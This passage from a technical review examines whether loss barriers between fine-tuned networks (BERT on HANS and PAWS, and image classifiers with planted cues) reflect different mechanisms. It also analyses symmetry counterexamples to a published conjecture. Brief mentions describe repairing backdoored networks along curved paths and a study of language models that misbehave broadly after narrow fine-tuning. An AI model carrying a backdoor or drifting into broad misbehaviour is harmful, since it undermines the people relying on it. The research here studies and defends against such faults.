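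For MNLI, they compare each cluster's best and average scores. The best network in the small cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS but only 1.0 below it on ordinary examples, so the clusters overlap less on HANS. However, the gap between the two averages is larger on ordinary examples, at 2.5 standard deviations compared with 1.9 on HANS. The 2.5 is rough, since it divides a difference of half a percentage point by a standard deviation rounded to 0.2 points. Their better argument is that the better networks do worse on the constituent cases in HANS, whereas they should do better on all the HANS cases if overall quality explained everything.

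Quality on ordinary QQP examples separates the clusters more sharply than quality on PAWS does. The clusters' averages differ by 7 standard deviations on ordinary QQP examples and 2.4 on PAWS. The best network in the small cluster is 5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on QQP, compared with 0.6 on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues concede that the heuristic PAWS was designed around may not correctly describe how the QQP clusters differ. On CoLA, quality on ordinary data does not explain the outlier, which is 0.06 standard deviations from the average there, based on the paper's scores (the paper reports 0.6).

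In all three comparisons, Juneja and colleagues measured ordinary performance and the convexity gap on the same validation sets, because the test labels are not public. This could exaggerate how closely the clusters match ordinary performance. Clusters computed from the training loss also tracked HANS accuracy, which suggests that the validation set does not explain the link with HANS.

They also tested whether the heuristic networks sit in sharper minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly.

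### Unit order, distance and the head

A barrier between two networks may only mean that their units are in a different order. Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to the units within each of BERT's attention heads, which combine information from different words. The methods left the units in their original order, as one would expect of networks that share a pre-trained start. Brown and colleagues' joined networks, which worked without any reordering, are also consistent with this. The search could have missed a reordering, but unit order is an unlikely explanation for these barriers.

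Distance is harder to rule out. When Juneja and colleagues clustered the networks by the straight-line distance between their weights, the clusters were about as clear as those from the convexity gap, and they predicted HANS accuracy well. In the extreme case, all the networks might lie around the edge of one symmetrical hill, so that the gap between two of them would depend only on how far apart they are. To check this, Juneja and colleagues plotted gap against distance. The same increase in the gap went with a larger increase in distance for pairs within a cluster than for pairs across clusters, although the two groups of points overlapped. This counts against the single hill, but distance may carry much of the same information as the barrier.

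The clusters also depend on the starting language model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had longer pre-training with a slightly different objective. Copies of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI did much better on HANS lexical overlap and formed no clear clusters, yet the barriers between them were about as large as those between BERT networks. For RoBERTa, then, a barrier between two fine-tuned copies is little evidence of which heuristic either one uses.

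The separate basins also depend on how the classifiers are trained. In ordinary fine-tuning, the head starts out random while the layers beneath it are already well trained, so early updates can distort those layers to fit the untrained head. Juneja and colleagues instead trained the head alone first, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then trained the whole network. Training only the head is a convex problem, so every run ends up with nearly the same head. The convexity gaps between the resulting networks became much smaller and the separate clusters disappeared, apart from one mild outlier, but the distribution of HANS lexical-overlap scores shifted only slightly.

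This last detail deserves more weight than Juneja and colleagues give it. If the barriers nearly vanished and the HANS scores hardly moved, much of the variation in heuristics probably survived among networks that were now close to linearly connected. Together with the wide spread inside the large BERT cluster, this suggests that networks in one basin can rely on a heuristic to quite different degrees. The RoBERTa result suggests that barriers can also appear without a matching difference in strategy. The close match between basin and heuristic is therefore specific to BERT under its standard fine-tuning recipe, and is clearest on MNLI.

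### What happens to HANS loss along a curved path

Juneja and colleagues also used the method of Garipov and colleagues to connect a heuristic network to a generalizing one by a path made of straight segments. The MNLI loss stayed nearly constant along the path, as expected, but the HANS lexical-overlap loss rose to a peak.

The straight line between such networks shows the opposite pattern, with a peak in the MNLI loss but not in the HANS loss. Between two heuristic networks, the HANS loss falls well below its value at the endpoints, but accuracy on HANS does not reliably improve. This can happen because a network on the line may give the same wrong answers with less confidence, which lowers the loss.

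The curved path runs through networks that are about as good as the endpoints on ordinary data but worse than either on HANS. Juneja and colleagues point out that fine-tuning finds generalizing networks even though the region of low MNLI loss around them contains many heuristic ones. A network's strategy can therefore change while its MNLI loss stays flat. If the straight-line barrier is informative for BERT, it must be because of where fine-tuning tends to end up, since the low-loss region contains both generalizing and heuristic networks. Consistent with this, networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as fine-tuning continued.

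### Newer language models

No published study appears to have repeated the HANS or PAWS comparison on language models newer than BERT and RoBERTa. Several later studies measure connectivity in fine-tuned language models, and each addresses part of the original claim.

The closest study is *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues. They made two copies of a network during fine-tuning, added a small disturbance to the weights of one, trained both on identical batches, and measured the training-loss barrier between them. Earlier and larger disturbances led to higher barriers, both in BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks, including CoLA, and in OLMo, a newer model that generates text, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. This confirms that runs from one pre-trained language model can end up in different basins, but Kwok and colleagues did not test whether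 models in different basins use different heuristics.

Their results also complicate the idea that RoBERTa's longer pre-training explains its lack of clusters. They started fine-tuning from BERT checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two inference tasks, the barriers were largest between models fine-tuned from the last checkpoint. Longer pre-training could also raise the barriers in OLMo. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that pre-training gradually brings the good regions for different tasks closer together, so the effect of pre-training may depend on whether the runs compared are on the same task. Kwok and colleagues also found little or no correlation between barrier and distance in fine-tuned language models, which makes it less likely that the barrier simply reflects how far apart the models are.

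The convexity gap seems worth measuring outside Juneja and colleagues' own networks. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) interpolated between BERT models that were pre-trained from different random weights and then fine-tuned on eight language tasks. Some of the loss curves were M-shaped, and on several tasks the loss dipped below that of both endpoints near α = 0.15 and 0.85. The ordinary barrier understates the rise after such a dip. Reordering units lowered the barrier on six of the eight tasks, which is unsurprising for models that do not share a starting point.

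*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares two adapters, small sets of added weights trained while the main model stays fixed. One learned a task in English and the other learned the same task in a second language. On natural language inference and question answering, performance was mostly flat along the line between them in weight space, and the English adapter already worked in the other language. On mathematics, the adapters were not linearly connected. This looks like the pattern in BERT, where connectivity follows generalization. However, the points on the line were scored on the second language, which is out-of-distribution for the English adapter, so the connectivity measurement partly includes the generalization it is meant to predict. Juneja and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring barriers on ordinary examples.

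*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares pairs of trained states that make a model behave in the same way, such as answering in French. Across 18 models, when two states were trained for the same behaviour from different seeds, the behaviour did not dip along the straight line between them. In 11 models, the study also compared a state trained on translated answers with one trained to imitate the model's responses under a written instruction. The weakest point on the line kept a median of 98% of the gain in the behaviour for French and German and 100% for Spanish, and never less than 86%. In this study, networks that shared a behaviour were therefore connected even when their training signals differed. The study did not test pairs of networks that perform equally well using different heuristics, so it cannot show whether a barrier would separate them.

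Larger models may have fewer separate basins to find. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, report that as language models grow, random changes to their weights do less harm, up to a threshold beyond which their abilities collapse. Changes in the worst direction remain harmful at any size. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They varied the learning schedule to push training towards other solutions. None of the strong runs behaved better overall at a similar or lower training loss. Perhaps only one kind of solution is easy to reach, but they did not report barriers between the runs, and the few schedules they tried may have missed the alternatives.

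## Are image classifiers that rely on a spurious cue linearly connected to those that do not?

The BERT classifiers learned different heuristics by chance, depending on the random seed, but Lubana and colleagues created the difference on purpose. They planted an artificial cue in some training images, so that some networks learned to use it and others never saw it. Curved low-loss paths joined the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after permutation alignment. In another experiment, they fine-tuned cue-reliant networks on images without the cue. Unless the learning rate was large or the cue had predicted the label perfectly, the networks stayed linearly connected to their starting point and kept using the cue. The fine-tuning result is more informative, because barriers between separately trained networks can have other causes.

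### Planting a cue

The experiments use three altered datasets. In CIFAR-10, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depends on the class, so every aeroplane image with the cue has its box in the same place. In CIFAR-100, the first digit of the class number sets the colour of the box and the second digit sets its position. For Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to one from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes, and always paired a given CIFAR-10 class with the same Fashion-MNIST class.

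They added the cue to a chosen share of the training images in each class. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13, two convolutional networks, for 100 epochs without randomly altering the images. The cues are easy to detect, and networks trained by gradient descent tend to pick up the simplest feature that predicts the label.

Four test sets show what a trained network uses. The table gives the scores one would expect on CIFAR-10 from two idealised networks, where guessing scores 10%:

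| Test set | What changes | Uses only the object | Uses only the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | nothing | normal accuracy | about 100% |
| Cue removed | the box disappears | normal accuracy | about 10% |
| Cue randomised | the box moves to a random class's position | normal accuracy | about 10% |
| Image randomised | another picture replaces the one under the box | about 10% | about 100% |

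In the last row the correct answer is still the class that the box indicates, so a high score is a bad sign.

Most of the cue-reliant networks fall between these two extremes. If 60% of the images carry a box, the network can only use the objects to label the other 40%, so it learns to recognise objects too, but it still follows the box when there is one. When every image has a box, the box is enough to label them all, and Lubana and colleagues found that networks trained this way ignored the natural image.

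Removing a cue and randomising it are also different tests. Lubana and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 2,500 plain images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 47.5% whether the box was absent, in the right place or in a random place. On Dominoes, accuracy was 48.5% without the clothing picture and 31% with it, whether or not the clothing matched the class. The Dominoes network had not learned which garment goes with which class, but the presence of any garment lowered its accuracy, so it was invariant to randomising the cue but not to removing it.

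### Curved paths

Lubana and colleagues looked for paths between a cue-reliant network θC and a cue-free network θN, trained on the original images. Their curved paths have the form

θ(t) = (1−t)²θC + 2t(1−t)θM + t²θN,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θM is a third set of weights that bends the curve. They trained θM by the method of Garipov and colleagues, once with cued images and once with plain ones.

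For both architectures and all three datasets, they found a curve that kept performance high on the kind of data used to train the curve, but not on the counterfactual test sets. Some change along the curve is unavoidable, since θC fails when the box moves and θN does not. As on the curved paths between BERT classifiers, the networks' strategy changes while performance on one dataset stays high.

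Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that a continuous low-loss path must exist between any two such solutions if the network has enough units. The proof relies on an earlier theorem, which assumes that the smallest network able to solve the task has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its units. That assumption excludes the case of interest here, two different ways to solve the task. They cite another result, for networks whose layers never widen towards the output, that may not need the assumption. The experimental curves do not depend on the proof.

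Earlier work had used curved paths to change what a network responds to. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studied networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker. A path trained on a small number of clean images contained repaired networks. The study also found paths with no barrier in ordinary loss but a barrier in robustness loss, which is the loss on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. In both studies, how networks along a path respond to unusual inputs depends on the data used to train the path.

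### Straight paths

The straight line between θC and θN crossed a barrier in these experiments, even after activation matching. Lubana and colleagues matched the units on the original images without cues, and saw no noticeable difference in a few trials that used cued images instead. They mostly plotted accuracy rather than loss, because loss has no upper limit and can become very large when the cue disappears.

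We would expect this barrier if connectivity tracks mechanism, but we would also expect it between two independently trained networks that both ignore the cue, because alignment often leaves a barrier between networks of standard width. Lubana and colleagues do not report widening theirs. A control would be to train two networks that ignore the cue from different seeds and align them in the same way. Lubana and colleagues describe such a control only for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial numerical data, where networks that used the same attribute could be connected after alignment. For ResNet-18 and VGG-13, we can't tell how much of the barrier comes from the cue.

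The two networks also saw different training images, which can create a barrier even without a planted cue. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of an untrained network on different halves of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Each half had the same number of images per class, and the two copies saw the classes in the same order. With batches of 32 images, interpolation between the copies produced loss barriers or large drops in accuracy for every architecture except networks with one hidden layer. They attribute this to small differences between the halves, such as a handwriting style or an animal breed that is more common in one by chance. The copies may have used slightly different features as a result, but nobody showed this.

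Hepburn and colleagues also give a reason to look at accuracy as well as loss. They found no barrier in test loss between two networks with three hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, yet networks made by mixing their weights lost about 16% in accuracy. The original networks had overfitted, so their test loss was already high. In a related comparison of networks trained from different starts, the barrier was clear on the training images, but the test loss only flattened. Mixing the weights seems to undo some of the overfitting, which lowers the test loss and hides the barrier. Lubana and colleagues trained without random image alterations, which normally limit overfitting, so their accuracy plots are a safer guide than their loss plots.

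### Fine-tuning on clean images

In the fine-tuning experiment, one network of each pair starts from the other, which removes the problem of independent training. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on cued images and trained them for another 100 epochs on images without cues, using different learning rates, which set the size of each step in weight space. They then tested the straight line between each network before and after fine-tuning, again after alignment.

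| Fine-tuning | Straight line, on cued images | Response to the counterfactual sets |
|---|---|---|
| Small or medium learning rate, cue on part of the images | no barrier | much as before, still uses the cue |
| Large learning rate | barrier | changed, now invariant to the cue |
| Cue on every image, any learning rate | barrier | changed |

The pattern held, with some variation in which rates counted as small enough, across both architectures and all three datasets.

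A related experiment gives numbers for how much of the cue survives. Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images with a cue on some of them, then fine-tuned it on the remaining 2,500 images, which were all clean. These are the average test accuracies over three runs:

| Share of cued images | Fine-tuning rate | Cue kept | Cue removed | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
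| 60% | small (0.001) | 98.7% | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% | medium (0.01) | 98.4% | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 90% | small (0.001) | 97.9% | 64.7% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% | medium (0.01) | 95.4% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |

After gentle fine-tuning, the network recognises about three-quarters of plain images correctly, but when the box is in the wrong place it usually predicts the class the box indicates. In the bottom row, the network is about halfway between the two idealised ones. Measuring the barrier along the straight line would be most useful for this network, because its partial reliance on the cue would show whether the barrier rises gradually or appears suddenly. Lubana and colleagues do not report barriers for the networks in this experiment.

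The networks relied less on the cue in Dominoes, which is harder to learn because it requires recognising a garment rather than locating a box. With 60% of images cued and the small learning rate, accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.5% with a random garment and 62.4% with a random CIFAR-10 picture. The strength of the effect therefore depends partly on how simple the planted cue is.

Fine-tuning on clean images does not remove the network's reliance on the box because none of these images contains a box, so none penalises the network for following it. The network can already recognise objects in these images, and fine-tuning only improves that ability. A network trained with a cue on every image has no such ability. Lubana and colleagues give this as the reason its mechanism has to change, even with a small learning rate.

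Fine-tuning with a large learning rate removed the reliance on the box, but with only 2,500 clean images, the resulting networks did poorly on ordinary images. Lubana and colleagues left them out of their results table. They compare this kind of fine-tuning to training from scratch, which reached only 47.5% on the same 2,500 images. When the training data contain the cue, a large learning rate can have the opposite effect. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) found that higher rates strengthened reliance on planted shortcuts and lower ones weakened it.

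### What the fine-tuning pairs support

The reported pairs are either connected and similar in behaviour, or disconnected and different. This pattern fits both the claim that a low barrier is necessary for a shared mechanism and the claim that it is sufficient. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, an earlier workshop version of the paper by Lubana and colleagues, claims that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar. The full paper instead conjectures that connectivity is necessary for similarity, though captions in its appendix still state the workshop version's claim.

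The learning rate could also cause both outcomes without any direct link between them. A small rate keeps the network close to where it started, so we would expect it to stay connected and to keep its old behaviour. Hepburn and colleagues use a formula from earlier work for the amount of random noise in training,

g = ε(N/B − 1),

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. Dividing the learning rate by ten divides the noise by ten. In their experiments on halves of MNIST, where no planted cue was involved, the barrier between two residual networks shrank as the learning rate fell or the batch grew, until the networks became linearly connected. So a lower barrier at a lower learning rate does not by itself point to the cue.

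The networks trained with a cue on every image crossed a barrier even at a small learning rate, so the learning rate alone does not determine whether a network crosses one. But these networks also started with a very high loss on clean images, and a high loss usually produces large gradients, so they may have moved much further than the other networks. Lubana and colleagues don't report the distances, which would help to separate the effect of changing mechanism from the effect of moving further.

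### Natural cues

The usual tests for natural spurious cues are Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto backgrounds that mostly match their habitat, and CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. No published study appears to have measured the barrier between networks that differ in their use of these cues. Lubana and colleagues left natural settings to future work and suggested using generative models to make the counterfactual images.

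The most important difference between planted boxes and natural cues is that a box can be left out of an image. Every photograph has a background, so a clean version of Waterbirds would need backgrounds that no longer predict the bird, and a network that relied on them would make mistakes. Fine-tuning on such data would directly penalise reliance on the cue, which fine-tuning on box-free images does not do. The finding that gentle fine-tuning leaves the cue in place may therefore partly result from how Lubana and colleagues defined clean data.

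Classifiers of natural images can also rely on several cues at once. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several attributes predicted the label equally well, and tested the networks on images where the attributes disagreed. On simple drawings of shapes, networks of three different architectures all used colour almost exclusively. On photographs of faces, they preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single attribute dominated. The three together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy, so the networks probably used at least one more cue that nobody had labelled. Such face classifiers cannot be neatly divided into those that use a cue and those that do not. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) also notes that, on real datasets, it is hard to determine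 whether a network relies on spurious features and by how much.

The order of preference was the same across ten random starts. Ordinary training on one dataset will therefore tend to yield networks with the same bias, unlike the BERT classifiers, whose biases differed by chance. To obtain networks that used the less favoured cue, Scimeca and colleagues had to train them on data where only that cue predicted the label. They report that networks relying on the preferred cues lie in flatter and much larger regions of weight space, but they did not test whether the two groups of networks are linearly connected. Such a test would have the same confound as Lubana and colleagues' work, because the two groups would have been trained on different data.

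Networks may also not store a natural cue in the same place as a box. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers did most of the encoding of the shortcut, while later layers were responsible for forgetting the useful features. Each layer's contribution to the encoding varied with the dataset and the architecture. Lubana and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* found to be the most resistant to planted shortcuts. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were the least resistant.

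The closest evidence from natural images is about shared errors. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a network on separate halves of CIFAR-10 under conditions that left them linearly connected, then compared them with networks trained from different random starts. Pairs of linearly connected ResNets made the same wrong prediction on 19.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for pairs from different starts. For VGG networks, the rates were 19.6% and 11.2%. Shared errors suggest that the networks process images similarly, but the connected networks also shared their starting weights, and the study didn't test which cues they used.

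They also trained copies of a VGG-like network on satellite images of the same places taken in different bands of light. The loss barrier on the straight line between two copies was close to zero, but the mixtures lost up to 15% in average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the correct labels. The drop was largest when the bands were far apart in frequency. So if two networks did rely on different natural cues, the loss barrier between them might be small even if mixing them had a large effect on performance.

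One natural case can be settled without measuring a barrier at all. Suppose two classifiers have identical features h(x) and differ only in their last linear layer, with weights WA and WB. The mixture's output is then

(αWA + (1−α)WB)h(x) = αWA h(x) + (1−α)WB h(x),

which is the same mixture of the two networks' outputs. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) uses this fact in comparing a pre-trained image classifier with a version whose last layer had further training. Their predictions differed on both ordinary and shifted images. Because the usual loss is convex in the outputs, the barrier between two such networks is exactly zero on any dataset.

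Retraining the last layer can change which cues a classifier uses. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) starts from the premise that a network that relies on a spurious cue often still has features useful for the task in its earlier layers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) cites several studies in which retraining only the last layer, on suitable data, greatly reduced reliance on spurious correlations. After such retraining, a bird classifier would respond differently to a changed background, but it would be linearly connected to the original classifier.

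## Does a shared mechanism guarantee a low barrier?

A shared mechanism does not guarantee a low barrier between unaligned networks, because two networks can compute the same function on every input and still have a barrier between them. Without such a guarantee, the barriers between the BERT clusters, or between the classifiers trained with planted boxes, can't by themselves prove that the networks work differently. Even the best possible alignment leaves a barrier between some very small networks that share a mechanism. It is not yet known whether this also happens in large networks, because no method can show that an alignment is the best one available.

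### The conjecture and the theorem

Lubana and colleagues propose this guarantee in their Conjecture 1, which is that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected "up to architectural symmetries". An architectural symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input, such as reordering the units of a layer. They narrow the qualifier to reordering in the appendix and omit it from the abstract.

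"No connection implies different mechanisms" is logically the same claim as "the same mechanism implies a connection". Their supporting theorem, as noted earlier, runs the other way:

| | As stated | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture 1 | no linear connection after alignment → different mechanisms | same mechanism → linear connection after alignment |
| Theorem 1 | reliance on attributes of different complexity → no linear connection after alignment | linear connection after alignment → reliance on attributes of equal complexity |

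The theorem is about networks that average the outputs of one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose two such networks fit the data perfectly, as does every network on the straight line between their weights. The output for each example is then constant along that line. Each unit's contribution to the output either changes linearly along the line or bends upward once, where the unit switches on or off. A sum of such contributions can be constant only if none of them bends, so each unit must be on for the same examples in both networks. Lubana and colleagues then argue that units used for a complex attribute switch on for a different share of examples than units used for a simple one. No reordering of the units makes them match, so the networks cannot be linearly connected.

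Proving the conjecture for this network would take two other steps. The easier one is to show that matching on/off patterns imply a connection. This holds here because, if no unit switches along the line between the two networks, mixing their weights mixes their outputs in the same proportions. The harder one is to show that networks with the same mechanism have matching patterns once their units are in the right order, which Lubana and colleagues do not prove.

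They tested the conjecture by training networks with 512 hidden units on 50,000 artificial examples. Some networks could use only a simple attribute, where one threshold separates the classes. Others could use only a complex one, where the classes alternate in bands along a line. Two networks that relied on the simple attribute were linearly connected without any alignment, because all their hidden units ended up switched on for every example. Two that relied on the complex attribute were linearly connected after their hidden units were reordered. These results support the conjecture, but only for networks whose output weights are fixed.

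### Rescaling a unit

When the output weights can vary, a new symmetry appears. Because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weight by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c does not change the network's output.

Take the small network from the first section, which has hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1) and computes f(x) = x. With c = 4, the hidden weights become (4, −4) and the output weights (1/4, −1/4). The function is unchanged:

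f(x) = ¼·relu(4x) − ¼·relu(−4x) = x.

Halfway between the two networks, the hidden weights are (2.5, −2.5) and the output weights (0.625, −0.625), so the averaged network computes 0.625 × 2.5x = 1.5625x. On the examples x = 1 and x = −1, the squared loss is 0.5625², or about 0.32. Both endpoints have zero loss, so the barrier is about 0.32.

Reordering does not help, because the units already match. Swapping them gives −0.5625x at the midpoint and a loss of about 2.44. The two networks share a mechanism, since they run the same algorithm with the same two units, and each unit is on for exactly the same inputs in both. Lubana and colleagues suggest that for networks in general, matching on/off patterns guarantee a linear connection after reordering, but this pair is a counterexample.

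The barrier grows quickly with the mismatch in scale. The midpoint computes [1 + (c + 1/c − 2)/4]x, which gives:

| c | Midpoint output | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.002x | under 0.00001 |
| 2 | 1.125x | 0.016 |
| 4 | 1.5625x | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3.025x | 4.1 |

Lubana and colleagues reply that ordinary training almost never reaches such lopsided weights. Networks usually train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for the original network and about 32 for the rescaled one. Lubana and colleagues cite earlier work in which weight decay leads to layers of balanced size, and conclude that someone would have to construct the unbalanced versions by hand, so they align only the order of units. Ainsworth and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the importance of rescaling and similar symmetries "remains unclear".

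A rough calculation supports the reply. If the steps are small, gradient descent on the loss alone preserves a unit's imbalance, w² − v², where w is its incoming weight and v its outgoing weight. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies this imbalance by e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the step sizes. Lubana and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0001, batches of 256 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold twice. They also used momentum, which makes the steps about ten times larger. With 50,000 images, t is about 8,600, so about 18% of the initial imbalance remains. A unit that started at (4, 1/4) would end near (1.78, 0.56), and the barrier would drop from 0.32 to about 0.007. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, about 98% of the imbalance would remain, so whether the reply holds depends on how the networks were trained.

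### Rotations inside attention heads

The reply does not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In an attention layer, each word produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one word's query with another's key determines how much the first word draws on the second. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The matrices W_Q and W_K produce a head's queries and keys, and the dot products depend on these matrices only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_Q·Uᵀ and W_K by W_K·U⁻¹ therefore leaves the dot products unchanged for any invertible matrix U. If the query and key vectors have one dimension, this is the rescaling symmetry again.

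With more dimensions, U can also be a rotation, which leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so weight decay penalises all rotations equally. Suppose two networks have identical heads, except that one has its queries and keys rotated by an angle φ in a plane. At the midpoint between the networks, that plane's contribution to the attention scores is multiplied by (1 + cos φ)/2, so it halves at 90 degrees and vanishes at 180. Lubana and colleagues argue that reordering matters because a random start is equally likely to have its units in any order. The same argument applies to rotations when the starting weights come from the usual bell curve, which is the same in every direction.

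Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, measured how much this matters. They used six-layer transformers for images and text, with four heads per layer. They replaced the first attention layer with random weights, retrained only that layer, and repeated this to get several versions. They then interpolated between pairs of versions under different kinds of alignment. The table gives the loss barrier as a share of the barrier without alignment, across four datasets and two ways of encoding word position:

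| Alignment of the attention layer | Remaining barrier |
|---|---|
| Order of the heads | 62–91% |
| Order of the heads, then a rotation or reflection within each | 10–16% |
| Order of the heads, then a further optimised transformation within each | 7–12% |

The versions came from ordinary training, so symmetries other than reordering affect networks that training reaches. Most of the improvement came from rotations and reflections. The final step, which can also stretch the vectors, added little, as expected if training had already balanced the scales.

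The right set of transformations also depends on the architecture. Many current language models use rotary encoding, which represents a word's position by rotating its queries and keys. Tran and colleagues prove that the symmetry between queries and keys then shrinks to rotations and scalings within separate pairs of coordinates. An alignment method designed for attention without rotary encoding could therefore change what such a model computes.

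### Symmetries that hold only on the data

The conjecture allows for symmetries that preserve the output on every possible input. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* argues that other, approximate symmetries can exist on the limited set of inputs a trained network encounters. It studies architectures designed to make units non-interchangeable, for example by fixing some of their weights at random values. Independently trained networks are linearly connected without alignment in some of these architectures but not in others. The paper attributes the failures to strong correlations within real inputs. A unit that does not receive a certain pixel may recover its value from neighbouring pixels, so two units can still exchange roles on the data even though the architecture distinguishes them.

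Whether two networks compute a given feature in the same unit depends on the smallest weights with which each unit can compute it. If one unit needs much smaller weights than the others, weight decay pushes every training run towards using that unit, so the feature ends up in the same place in both networks.

Such symmetries break the conjecture, as a small example shows. Let a network have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 or −1. In the training data they are always equal, and the task is to output their shared value. Unit 1 can see only x₁ and unit 2 only x₂. Training can reach either of these networks, depending on the signs of the starting weights:

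A: f = relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂)

B: f = relu(x₂) − relu(−x₁)

A and B both have zero loss. They output (x₁ + x₂)/2 on all four combinations of the two attributes, including those that never occur in training. Since changing the attributes never makes their outputs differ, they are mechanistically similar by Lubana and colleagues' definition.

There is nevertheless a barrier between them. Unit 1's hidden weight is positive in A and negative in B, so it passes through zero somewhere on the line. At that point the output depends only on unit 2, and a single ReLU unit outputs zero for either x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1. The network therefore has a squared error of 1 on at least one of the two training examples, so the average squared loss is at least 0.5. Rescaling the units moves the crossing point but cannot remove it, and the units cannot be swapped because they take different inputs. If training includes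 all four input combinations, with (x₁ + x₂)/2 as the target, the barrier is still at least 0.375, so the example does not depend on correlated inputs.

Also allowing transformations that preserve the output only on the data would save the conjecture, but only by making it true by definition for networks that behave identically on the data. We could then turn B directly into A, so a barrier between them would never mean anything. The conjecture is informative only if we decide in advance which transformations count, and the architecture alone does not settle this.

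Another problem is that the definition of similarity counts the earlier networks P and Q as similar even though they rely on opposite attributes. A barrier between them would therefore refute the conjecture as worded, but the conjecture was meant to explain such barriers.

### Width and shrinking activations

Mixing weights can also weaken the signals that pass through a network. Suppose two matched units have activations with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across examples. The average of the two activations has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.4, 70% of the variance remains, and if every layer kept only 70%, about 3% would remain after ten layers. The later layers would then receive much weaker signals than they did during training. This can happen even when the networks use the same features, for instance if one of them stores a rotated or overlapping combination of features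 in each unit, so that no reordering matches the units well. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2023) proposes renormalising the activations after permutation to correct this.

Ito and colleagues describe an extreme case in very wide networks, where the two networks hardly interfere with each other inside the mixture. At the midpoint, the activations in layer ℓ are then the average of the two networks' activations multiplied by 2^(1−ℓ), which is about 1/1,000 by the eleventh layer. This shrinkage explains why they had to rescale the outputs before the loss barrier approached zero. Part of a loss barrier may therefore come only from the scale of the outputs.

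Besides the 32-fold widening of residual networks, weight matching needed VGG-16 to be four times wider to remove the barrier on CIFAR-10, according to Ito and colleagues. They also found that sufficiently wide networks could be mixed with little loss of accuracy even after random reordering, and that weight matching made the barrier larger in three of their four settings. For VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 7.0 points after weight matching and by 1.3 without it. These results suggest a different explanation from the usual one, which is that a wider layer has more possible orderings, so a good one is more likely to exist.

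Ito and colleagues attribute the effect of width to low-rank weight matrices, which act on only a few directions and leave room for the other network's signals. When they weakened weight decay, which raises the rank, even wide networks stopped being linearly connected. They did not check whether these networks relied on different attributes, so the mechanism may have changed. But the task was the same, and a barrier that depends on width and weight decay is hard to interpret as evidence about mechanism.

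### Why a measured barrier is only an upper bound

The conjecture is about the lowest barrier that any allowed alignment can achieve:

B*(θA, θB) = min over g of B(θA, g(θB)),

where g runs over the symmetries. An experiment tries one or a few choices of g, and the barrier it reports can only be equal to or higher than this minimum. A low measured barrier therefore proves that a linear connection exists. A high one may only mean that the search missed a better alignment, and the conjecture lets us infer different mechanisms only if the minimum itself is high.

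Finding the minimum is hard even for reordering alone. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that weight matching is NP-hard and that, for networks with more than two layers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one. Weight matching and the activation matching that Lubana and colleagues used also optimise stand-ins for the barrier.

Four attention heads can be ordered in only 24 ways, so Tran and colleagues could try them all. The order their method chose ranked between second and fifth on average, although its barrier was close to the lowest. No one can try every order for a layer with hundreds of units.

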